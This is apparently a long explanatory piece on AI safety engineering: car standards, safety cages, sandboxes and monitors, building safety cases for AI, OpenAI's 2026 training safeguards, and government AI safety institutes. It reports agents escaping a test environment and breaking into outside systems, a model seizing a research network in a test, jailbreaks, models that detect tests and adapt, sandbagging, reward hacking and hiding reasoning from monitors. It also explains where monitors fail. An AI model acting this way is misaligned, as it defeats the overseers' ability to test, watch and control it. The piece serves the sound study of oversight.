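The specification for cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), addresses dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" as well as by hardware faults and systematic errors. It therefore covers a misread sign even if nothing in the car has broken. Carmakers are still working to this specification, although ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. By 7 October, ISO had registered a project for a full international standard, listed as ISO's *Road Vehicles*.

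Aircraft and medical devices have their own rules, but the engineers who build them use some of the same designs. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* for 2026 includes a report on a "safety cage" for satellite navigation and AI-based positioning. A safety cage is simpler software that checks a complicated component's output and blocks values outside safe limits. Another paper on the programme defends keeping the AI in medical machines separate from the parts that must not fail, a design called architectural segregation.

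The specialists who write and apply these standards often work on several at once. For example, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, who has assessed and certified products since 1987, has taken part in work on TR 5469, its successor and UL 4600.

A safety engineer would find the agent harder to assess than the car. The first step in an assessment is to state what the product is for and whom it could hurt, and neither can be stated completely for a general-purpose agent. A company could still narrow the agent's task. An agent that may only edit one program and has no access to passwords has something like an operational design domain.

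### Evaluations, safeguards and test environments

Engineers at frontier developers rarely work on such a narrow product. They build one model that millions of people will use for different purposes, and some of them will try to misuse it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, as a speaker and describes his job as preventing misuse of the company's model, Claude.

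An engineer might study the agent with the password by building a copy of a company's network, leaving a password where the agent can find it and asking for the repair. The engineer runs the test several hundred times and counts how often the agent uses the password. The copy has to be a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems, because otherwise the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Building a sandbox is also safety engineering, and it can go wrong, as the configuration mistake in UK AISI's Zero Energy test showed.

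After the test, the engineer can add safeguards. The most reliable is to keep the password out of the agent's reach. Where the agent needs wide access to be useful, the developer can use a second model to monitor its actions and pass suspicious ones to a person. But harmful actions are rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 10,000 alarms, of which only 90 are real. Developers can reduce the number that people have to review by screening every action with a cheap monitor and checking the flagged ones with a more accurate one, though the second monitor never sees harmful actions that the first one misses.

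The calculation for the stop sign does not carry over well to this work because it assumes that tests are a fair sample of real use, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said that universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, had succeeded against frontier models within a week of testing. A low average failure rate offers little protection if anyone can find such a prompt and share it. The agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Red-teaming and monitoring in real use therefore matter more here than for a component that reads road signs.

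Attackers can target driving systems too. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, which made an image classifier take it for a speed-limit sign. A red team at an AI company would recognise the method. Testing on ordinary worn and snow-covered signs would probably not reveal the weakness.

### Shared tools and separate conferences

The traditions use separate vocabularies but have been in contact since at least 2014, when MIRI's discussion cited John Rushby's 2013 SAFECOMP paper on safety cases. The call for the first WAISE, circulated by Faria (2018) in *WAISE 2018*, included all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alongside certification and standards. Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell sat on the workshop's steering committee with Koopman. On the frontier side, the online textbook *AI Safety Book* draws general lessons from aircraft and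 nuclear power plants and cites Nancy Leveson and Charles Perrow, two classic writers on industrial accidents.

Some of the tools are closely related. A sandbox is a practical form of Yampolskiy's confinement, and a safety cage constrains a navigation system in roughly the way a filter constrains a chatbot. Engineers who build safety cages and those who build filters could learn from each other about how barriers fail.

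They seldom seem to read each other's current work, though. Yampolskiy's original paper cites machine ethics, biometrics and the philosophy of superintelligence, but nothing on the safety of cars, aircraft or power plants. In the main programme of SAFECOMP 2026, a few titles mention language models or foundation models, and none mentions alignment, jailbreaks or reward hacking. Titles are weak evidence, and WAISE had its own programme. But the organisers of a 2026 workshop still saw a need to "bridge the dependability and AI research communities", according to the University of Kent's *About AI-SS 2026*.

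The separation matters most when a general-purpose model is built into a safety-critical product. SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* for 2026 includes an appraisal by Feakins, Habli and colleagues of the functional safety of language models in cars. If such a model runs in a data centre, ISO/PAS 8800 covers its interactions with the vehicle but not its development. Even if the model's developer has thoroughly tested whether it helps people with weapons or cyberattacks, the carmaker would still not know how often it gives drivers dangerous answers.

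## How a safety case for an AI system is built and where it fails

A carmaker that wanted to install such a model would have to explain in writing why the remaining danger was acceptable. Engineers call this document a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain and treat the case as a document that its owners revise throughout the system's life. One of the best-known uses of safety cases followed the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case. Operators in British waters now may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted a safety case for it.

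This arrangement makes the operator responsible for finding the dangers and showing that it has dealt with them. An inspector with a checklist could only confirm that the operator had followed rules written for earlier platforms. The method is appealing for AI in large part because a new model may be able to do things that nobody foresaw when writing the existing rules.

### From hazards to requirements

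A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A requirement is something the system must do, or must never do, to control a hazard. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

In the earlier example of an agent that finds an administrator's password while repairing a program, the hazard is that the agent can log in to a database unrelated to its task. If this damaged records in one repair out of 10,000, and each accident cost $50,000 to fix, the average loss would be $5 per repair. A one-in-ten-million chance per repair of a $50 million loss has the same average, so engineers usually record likelihood and severity separately. One requirement might be that the agent can never log in to a system the user has not listed. Engineers could largely meet it by removing stored passwords. The residual risk would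 include the agent finding a password that an employee had pasted into an ordinary text file.

Finding the hazards is usually harder than defining them. In a traditional analysis, engineers consider how each component could break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact dangerously. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For the agent, the diagram would include the user who gives the instructions, a second model that monitors the agent, and an engineer who receives the monitor's alerts and can stop the run.

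The analysts next ask how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson's method has four possibilities, which for the engineer's "stop" command would be as follows:

- The engineer does not stop the agent when it logs in to the database.
- The engineer stops the agent halfway through a legitimate change, which leaves the records corrupted.
- The engineer stops the agent too late, after it has deleted the records.
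- The engineer lets the agent resume too soon, before anyone has changed the password.

Finally, the analysts look for what might cause each of these. The stop might come too late because the monitor reads only the agent's own summary of its work, or because the alert goes to somebody who is asleep. No component has broken in either case. The second cause suggests a new requirement that the run pause automatically if nobody answers an alert within a few minutes.

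### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to release a small model, M, as an assistant for office staff. Its engineers begin by describing M's use and setting. Customers will reach M through a website, where it can chat and run short programs, and the company will keep the weights private. The hazard is that M could help someone with no security training take over a company's computer network.

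The engineers' main claim is that M gives such people no meaningful help with this task. They have to define "meaningful" with a number, because otherwise no result could prove the claim wrong. They decide that M must not raise the share of novices who succeed within a week by more than five percentage points over the share who succeed with only the internet.

The engineers intend to show that M lacks the necessary ability, an approach specialists call an inability argument. This argument does not depend on M refusing anything, so the testers remove the refusals first. The engineers then divide the main claim into four sub-claims, all of which must be true, and record the evidence and doubts for each.

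| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks cover the ways M could help an attacker | Security specialists' review of past attacks | Attackers may find a route that nobody has used before |
| M cannot do the tasks itself | Runs on simulated networks, with good software tools | M may have held back, or better tools may appear after release |
| M does not help novices do the tasks | An uplift study | Volunteers may try less hard than criminals |
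| Customers get the model that the engineers tested | Records of every version, and a rule to repeat the tests after any change | A thief could copy the weights and train M further |

Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that a critic can point to the weak branch. In this example, that might be the uplift study. Suppose 4 of 100 novices succeed with the internet alone and 5 of another 100 succeed with both the internet and M. The difference is one percentage point, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +7 points, so the study cannot rule out an increase of more than five points. With 400 people in each group and the same proportions, the interval would be about −2 to +4, which would support the sub-claim.

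Doubts about individual sub-claims also add up. If reviewers give each of the four sub-claims a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent. The company can then collect more evidence, make a narrower claim, add safeguards or decide against release. If it releases the system, a named person must accept the remaining risk.

The simplest argument a developer can make is that its model is unable to cause the harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run of UK AISI's Zero Energy test, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the model lacks the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but failing on one difficult network doesn't show that it would fail on the many easier ones that real companies run. For a capable model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards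 would stop the harm or that the model would not attempt it. Both arguments are harder to support because they depend on how the model and its users will behave.

### What 300 clean tests can support

Suppose testers make 300 requests and the AI system never gives dangerous help. The true failure rate might be zero, but if it were 1 per cent, testers would still see no failures in 300 requests about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

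As with the stop signs, the upper bound after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4.7 million. This may be affordable for short questions that a program can mark, but it is far too expensive for long tasks. The median Zero Energy run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so three million runs would cost about $500 million.

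The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the testers have only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of about 10 per cent. The calculation further assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If their marking program misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2 per cent. Finally, it assumes that the model and the software around it stay the same after the test.

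The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might answer the first question properly but give harmful information later, after the user has gradually changed the context. A test made up of three hundred opening questions would not detect this, however carefully they were chosen.

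Adversarial users make the problem worse in two ways. First, they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Second, they search for weaknesses instead of sampling at random, so even a very rare weakness matters. Suppose one wording in ten million defeats the safeguards. Three million random tests would miss it about three times out of four, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the failure rate for that person is close to 100 per cent. This affects inability arguments less because the testers have already removed the model's refusals, but a determined user may still get more out of the model than the testers did.

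A model that recognises a test causes a different problem. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 tests and behaves well in those only because it is being watched. Only the other 30 tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound is again about 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the testers have learned nothing about how it behaves unobserved. The equivalent problem in a test of ability is a model that deliberately performs badly. Testers can look for this by training a copy of the model on the task, which may bring out the hidden skill. In early December 2026, OpenAI reported that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, which credits the report to The Decoder.

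Even after three million perfect trials, the argument itself could still be mistaken. Suppose engineers claim a failure rate of one in a million but admit a 1 per cent chance that one of their assumptions is wrong, in which case the rate would be one in a thousand. The overall rate is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake. Past a certain point, a developer gains more by having somebody check the assumptions than by running more tests.

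### From the 2024 proposals to OpenAI's training rules

Safety cases for frontier models became a prominent idea in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) noted that aviation and nuclear power already used safety cases, and argued that they could help with both self-regulation by companies and regulation by governments. In November 2024, researchers at UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl worked, published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template starts from the ways an attack could cause harm, derives test tasks from them and connects the results to the main claim, as in the example of M.

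Anthropic adopted the institute's definition of a safety case and published sketches of some arguments it might make for its own future models. It stressed that these were outlines and that a full case could easily be hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a good case would instead be an argument others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The limit could apply to training a model as well as to releasing it. Most attention at the time went to release, because people assumed a model still in the laboratory could do little damage.

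Events in the summer of 2026 undermined that assumption. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It was also delaying its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, a weaker demand than a full safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

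The technical part of the accompanying guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, staff and AI agents look for flaws in the training tasks that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which this blocks a run, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. The programs that score a model's work should not see its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide its intentions from the monitors. For containment, OpenAI wants repeated attacks on its own sandboxes and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. If staff do not answer a priority alert from the monitoring system in time, the run pauses automatically.

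OpenAI also set out a procedure for challenging the argument, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An employee from outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the evidence. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

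These are sensible rules, and the last one makes the safety case a working document in the sense Feakins and colleagues have in mind. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by staff or customers, and OpenAI was still introducing them internally when it published them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, judged that full adoption would put the company far ahead of existing practice, but he doubted that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

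By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system as the model gains access to the outside world. The safety case therefore has to change at each stage, since evidence that a sandbox is secure does little to show that a model is safe once customers can connect it to their own files. Outsiders could check the steps of a published safety case, so an announcement that such cases exist is much weaker evidence.

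Around the start of December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. To measure capability, they favoured combining perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity scores, but they come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A safety case that relied on perplexity alone would therefore have weak support for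 one of its top-level claims.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can write a safety case for a general-purpose model, since nobody can completely specify its uses. Defenders reply that a case can concern a single harm. The engineers assessing M had to define only one harmful task and the kind of person who might attempt it, rather than everything an office assistant might do. This is a good answer for each case, but a developer with ten such cases has dealt with only ten harms and cannot conclude that the model is safe in general. Developers can reasonably give priority to the few harms that would be catastrophic, provided they state which harms they have left out.

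A safety case can also miss hazards that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. The company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. A safety case based on those evaluations could have been wrong even if it was honest and well organised. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. It saw the episode as support for "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system in stages and learns from what goes wrong.

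David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before leaving in October 2026, considers this approach reactive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that fixing problems as they appear makes failures inevitable, and that AI laboratories work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineers or the aviation industry. Learning from mistakes works well when the damage is small and reversible, as it apparently was for the long-task model, but it cannot support a claim about a disaster that would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

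STPA partly helps, because analysts who start from losses and controls do not need to foresee every cause. A rule that stops an agent's run when nobody answers an alert helps even if no analyst imagined the cause, as long as the monitor notices that something is wrong. Thezvi worries about the "enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's guidelines. A list of risks protects best against the risks on it. Analysts can reduce this weakness by asking what would limit the damage if the list were incomplete, but they cannot remove it.

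The oldest objection is that the people who write a safety case work for a company that wants to launch the product, so they may collect evidence that supports the claim and overlook the rest. This has happened in older industries. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the case largely as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. Leveson has criticised safety cases for the same reason, and thinks engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

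OpenAI's dissent report assigns somebody this task, which is the best internal response a company can make. But the dissenter and the three people with a veto all work for the company that wants the model, and the research leader may be responsible for delivering it. Thezvi would extend the veto to board members and technical staff, so that it does not rest with one level of management. In October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety staff need to work closely with outside experts and to disagree openly without fear. They have their own dispute with OpenAI, but they know the work. Wang co-led the company's safety cases programme after leading a team at UK AISI.

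Outside reviewers would help only if they could see the evidence and their conclusions had consequences. The British offshore regulator can reject a weak case and keep the platform shut. Altman and Brockman left open how their proposed limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

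## What a government AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that evaluates advanced AI. Its staff could test the claims in a developer's safety case. But most institutes have no regulatory powers, so they could not block a model by rejecting its safety case, as the British offshore regulator can block an oil platform. In November 2024, Britain's AISI stressed in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

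Some supporters hoped for something closer to a certificate. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the US road-safety agency as a template. The agency crash-tests cars and awards up to five stars, which carmakers use in their advertising. AI companies could likewise tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests. However, the road-safety agency also sets compulsory standards, and its tests cover a few well-understood kinds of collision, whereas the British institute accepts that no single test can determine whether an AI model is dangerous.

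### From a British taskforce to three institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) Ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, notes that people usually credit Britain with the idea of an AI safety institute.

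The institute's launch coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The participating governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk. They agreed that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, a term they also applied to some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. Their main concerns were deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

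This wording gave the new institutes a fairly narrow subject. For example, a simple hiring program that discriminates against women can do harm, but it is not a frontier risk as the declaration uses the term. The British institute also provided the secretariat for the scientific report that came out of the summit.

The United States announced its own institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024 and put its institute in a public agency that promotes information technology. Japan had led the Hiroshima Process, an effort by the G7 group of rich democracies to agree on rules for AI.

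### Three characteristics and three functions

Araujo and colleagues call these three bodies the first wave and find that they share three characteristics.

- **They are technical government bodies.** Being part of the state helps them negotiate access to unreleased models and may let them see sensitive information from other agencies. They also hired well-known researchers. Paul Christiano, one of the authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, joined the American institute.
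- **They have a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI.** Other departments handle AI in schools, hospitals or the job market.
- **They have no regulatory powers.** This spares them the procedures that a body needs if it can punish companies, and it keeps them out of some political disputes.

The same analysis identifies three functions: research, standards and international cooperation. Evaluations are part of all three. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Developing a reliable test is research. Writing down the method so that companies can repeat it is a step towards a standard. Agreeing on the method with a foreign institute so that they can compare results is international cooperation.

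An institute's work on standards can include developing them, which means finding and describing good practice, and setting them, which means giving them official force or at least official approval. The British institute developed standards but left setting them to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The American institute published draft guidance on misuse and hoped to influence official standards at home and abroad.

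Three institutes are a small sample, and in October 2024 they were doing quite different amounts of testing. Only the British institute had published substantial work on specific evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would not conduct research and development. It intended to survey the field, examine evaluation methods and use other institutes' results. The description of evaluations as the core activity therefore fitted Britain well, but in Japan evaluations were mostly a subject the staff would study.

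The three characteristics also fit at least one body that nobody calls an AI safety institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs Safeguarded AI, a governmental, technical programme that is concerned with the safety of advanced AI and cannot regulate anyone. But the programme funds research and does not routinely test other organisations' models. A definition therefore has to include evaluating models, or at least helping others to evaluate them.

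### The institutes compared

The table describes each body mostly as its government set it up or announced it, with later changes for Britain and the United States.

| Jurisdiction | Body and host | Legal status | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until summer 2026 and the Cabinet Office since | Part of a government department, without statutory powers | Testing models, research on safeguards and alignment |
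| United States | CAISSI, within NIST | Part of a federal agency, works through voluntary agreements | Testing American and foreign models, voluntary standards |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a public agency, without regulatory powers | Reviewing evaluation methods, guidance for business |
| European Union | AI Office, European Commission | Regulator under the EU AI Act | Codes of practice, enforcement and evaluations |
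| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, federal innovation ministry | Part of a ministry, without regulatory powers | Research and evaluation methods |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of existing public bodies | No separate legal identity | Evaluation and security research |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University centre that the government designated as its institute | Research and testing methods |
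| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit of a state-funded research institute | Evaluation, policy research |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, federal industry department | Part of a ministry, announced in November 2025 | Testing, advice to regulators |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, under the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Government hub with partner universities | Research suited to Indian languages and conditions |
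| China | No single institute; an association of research bodies represents the country abroad | Association without regulatory powers | International exchange, with research done by members |

The EU AI Office is the hardest case to classify. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of institutes, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. CSIS counts it among the institutes, while Araujo and colleagues treat it as similar to the first wave but distinct. They also write that it regulates the whole European AI market, which is too broad, because national authorities enforce much of the Act.

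The AI Office oversees a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that don't follow it must prove compliance by other, more burdensome means. Ignoring a voluntary NIST guideline creates no such extra work.

It is unclear whether the institutes in Singapore and France are separate government bodies. The Singaporean government gave a new role to a university centre it had funded since 2022. The French government brought together several existing organisations, including the national metrology laboratory and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. Both arrangements use expertise the state was already paying for, but they make it harder to tell which staff and budget belong to the institute.

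India's government had other priorities from the beginning. Indian policy discussions in 2024 focused on what AI could do for health, education and agriculture, though participants accepted that safety mattered. Araujo and colleagues expected that a second wave of institutes with more interest in innovation might appeal to developing countries for this reason.

China has done some of this work without an institute. A national standards committee, TC260, published guidance on testing the output of generative AI. The listed risks include ethnic discrimination and leaked trade secrets, which would be recognised as risks in any country, as well as some specific to China, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Under the guidance, companies should also pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, but they don't have to take any particular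 measures against them.

Foreigners looking for China's counterpart to the British institute first found a Chinese AI Safety Network, which had a website in English but not in Chinese in 2024 and apparently had little government involvement. In February 2025, several leading Chinese research organisations presented a new association as the country's counterpart. The association can send people to international meetings, but it fits the definition less well than any of the ministry-based institutes do.

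As more countries set up institutes, they risk repeating one another's tests. Araujo and colleagues suggested that each could specialise. Japan, which has a place in the semiconductor supply chain, might study how to govern the chips used to train AI, while Britain and Canada concentrated on research. But a government that left cyber testing to an ally would have to trust the ally to share its results, including those on models built by the ally's own companies.

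### The international network

Ten governments and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The statement called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, meaning that each should be able to use the others' work. It said cooperation "may include" shared research, information and evaluations, but set no specific goals. CSIS urged the members to agree on deliverables and deadlines.

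Italy and Germany signed in Seoul but were not founding members of the network that followed, and Kenya joined instead. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A country could join before it had an institute, as Australia did a year before announcing one.

The members met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), gave four priorities:

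1. **Research** on the risks and abilities of advanced AI.
2. **Testing**, including possible joint exercises.
3. **Guidance** on how to interpret test results.
4. **Inclusion**, which meant sharing tools and information with countries at all levels of development.

Britain and the United States had already run several tests together under an agreement they signed in April 2024. Around the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean staff led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Testing an unreleased model would have been harder, because a company willing to share its secrets with one government may not want to share them with ten. In 2025 members tested AI agents together, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

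Joint testing is useful mainly because two institutes can test the same model and get different results. One may allow the model more time or better software tools, or mark its answers more strictly. Unless the institutes know about these differences, they cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or only used different methods.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities". The ten members stayed the same. The 2024 mission statement had included reducing harm and widening access to AI's benefits, while the 2025 announcement emphasised measurement and presented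 public trust as a way to increase AI adoption.

The network's later work fits that emphasis. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guidance. The guidance advises outside evaluators to define what a test is for before choosing it, record the settings that affect comparisons, and keep proper logs. It also covers elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a low score does not merely reflect poor instructions.

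Three members published essays on questions the guidance does not answer. The Singaporean institute discussed how to test a whole system, including its tools and surrounding software, rather than the model alone. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking which decision their results could change. The network plans further guidance on agents.

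Two and a half years after the first Seoul meeting, the members have a common method to recommend, but none of them has to follow it. Some members also have opposed aims. The American member's official remit now includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and another member is the EU's AI regulator. CSIS had seen the regulator's membership as a reason for the United States to take part, since most developers that the European rules would affect were American.

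### What changed with the names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office.

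Much of this matched what the staff already did. In November 2024 the institute had listed five subjects for its evaluations: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, agents acting on their own, safeguards, and effects on society. It did not name bias, though bias might have come under the last of these. Its mission had been to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI, and is now to give them a scientific understanding of the risks. It still studies alignment and loss of control, which are not security problems in the ordinary sense. When it changed its name, the institute ruled out a possible expansion into bias and added work on crime, but kept its main research programme.

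In its first-year review, AISI described government plans to put it on a statutory footing, which would have given it more power and independence. In 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described it as relying on companies' goodwill.

In late May 2025, officials were considering a new name for the American AI safety institute that kept the word "safety", and an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the institute's first new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's tasks, which can be compared with the institute's plans of May 2024.

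| Subject | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Evaluations | Test advanced systems before release for existing and emerging risks | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Guidance | Safety guidelines and tools, including ways to detect synthetic content | Security guidelines and help with voluntary industry standards |
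| Foreign systems | Not among its three stated goals | Assess adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors |
| International work | Support coordination on AI safety | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and seek American dominance of standards |

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators under the guise of national security. This described the institute's work poorly, since it had no power to regulate or censor anyone. But the new remit limited its risk evaluations to "demonstrable" dangers, which could discourage staff from looking for problems that nobody has yet seen, such as a model hiding its abilities. The remit also added foreign competition as a subject, and NIST's website lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

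The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group had organised letters from AI companies asking Congress to give the institute a legal basis, so it had reason to stress continuity. It was largely right about the testing of cyber and weapons risks, but less so about the institute's international role, where the government replaced a shared safety agenda with a national one.

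The second American change was mainly one of wording. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official material. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, presumably because of the order.

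The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* differs from the June 2025 list in only two ways. "SI" replaces "AI", and the centre now works with "NIST staff" instead of a particular named laboratory. The new wording is not evidence of a new mandate to study machines far more capable than people, which is what "superintelligence" means in Bostrom's book.

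In 2024 NIST set up a consortium alongside the institute so that companies, universities and other groups could contribute to its work. It began with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In May 2026 the AI Safety Consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, following a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

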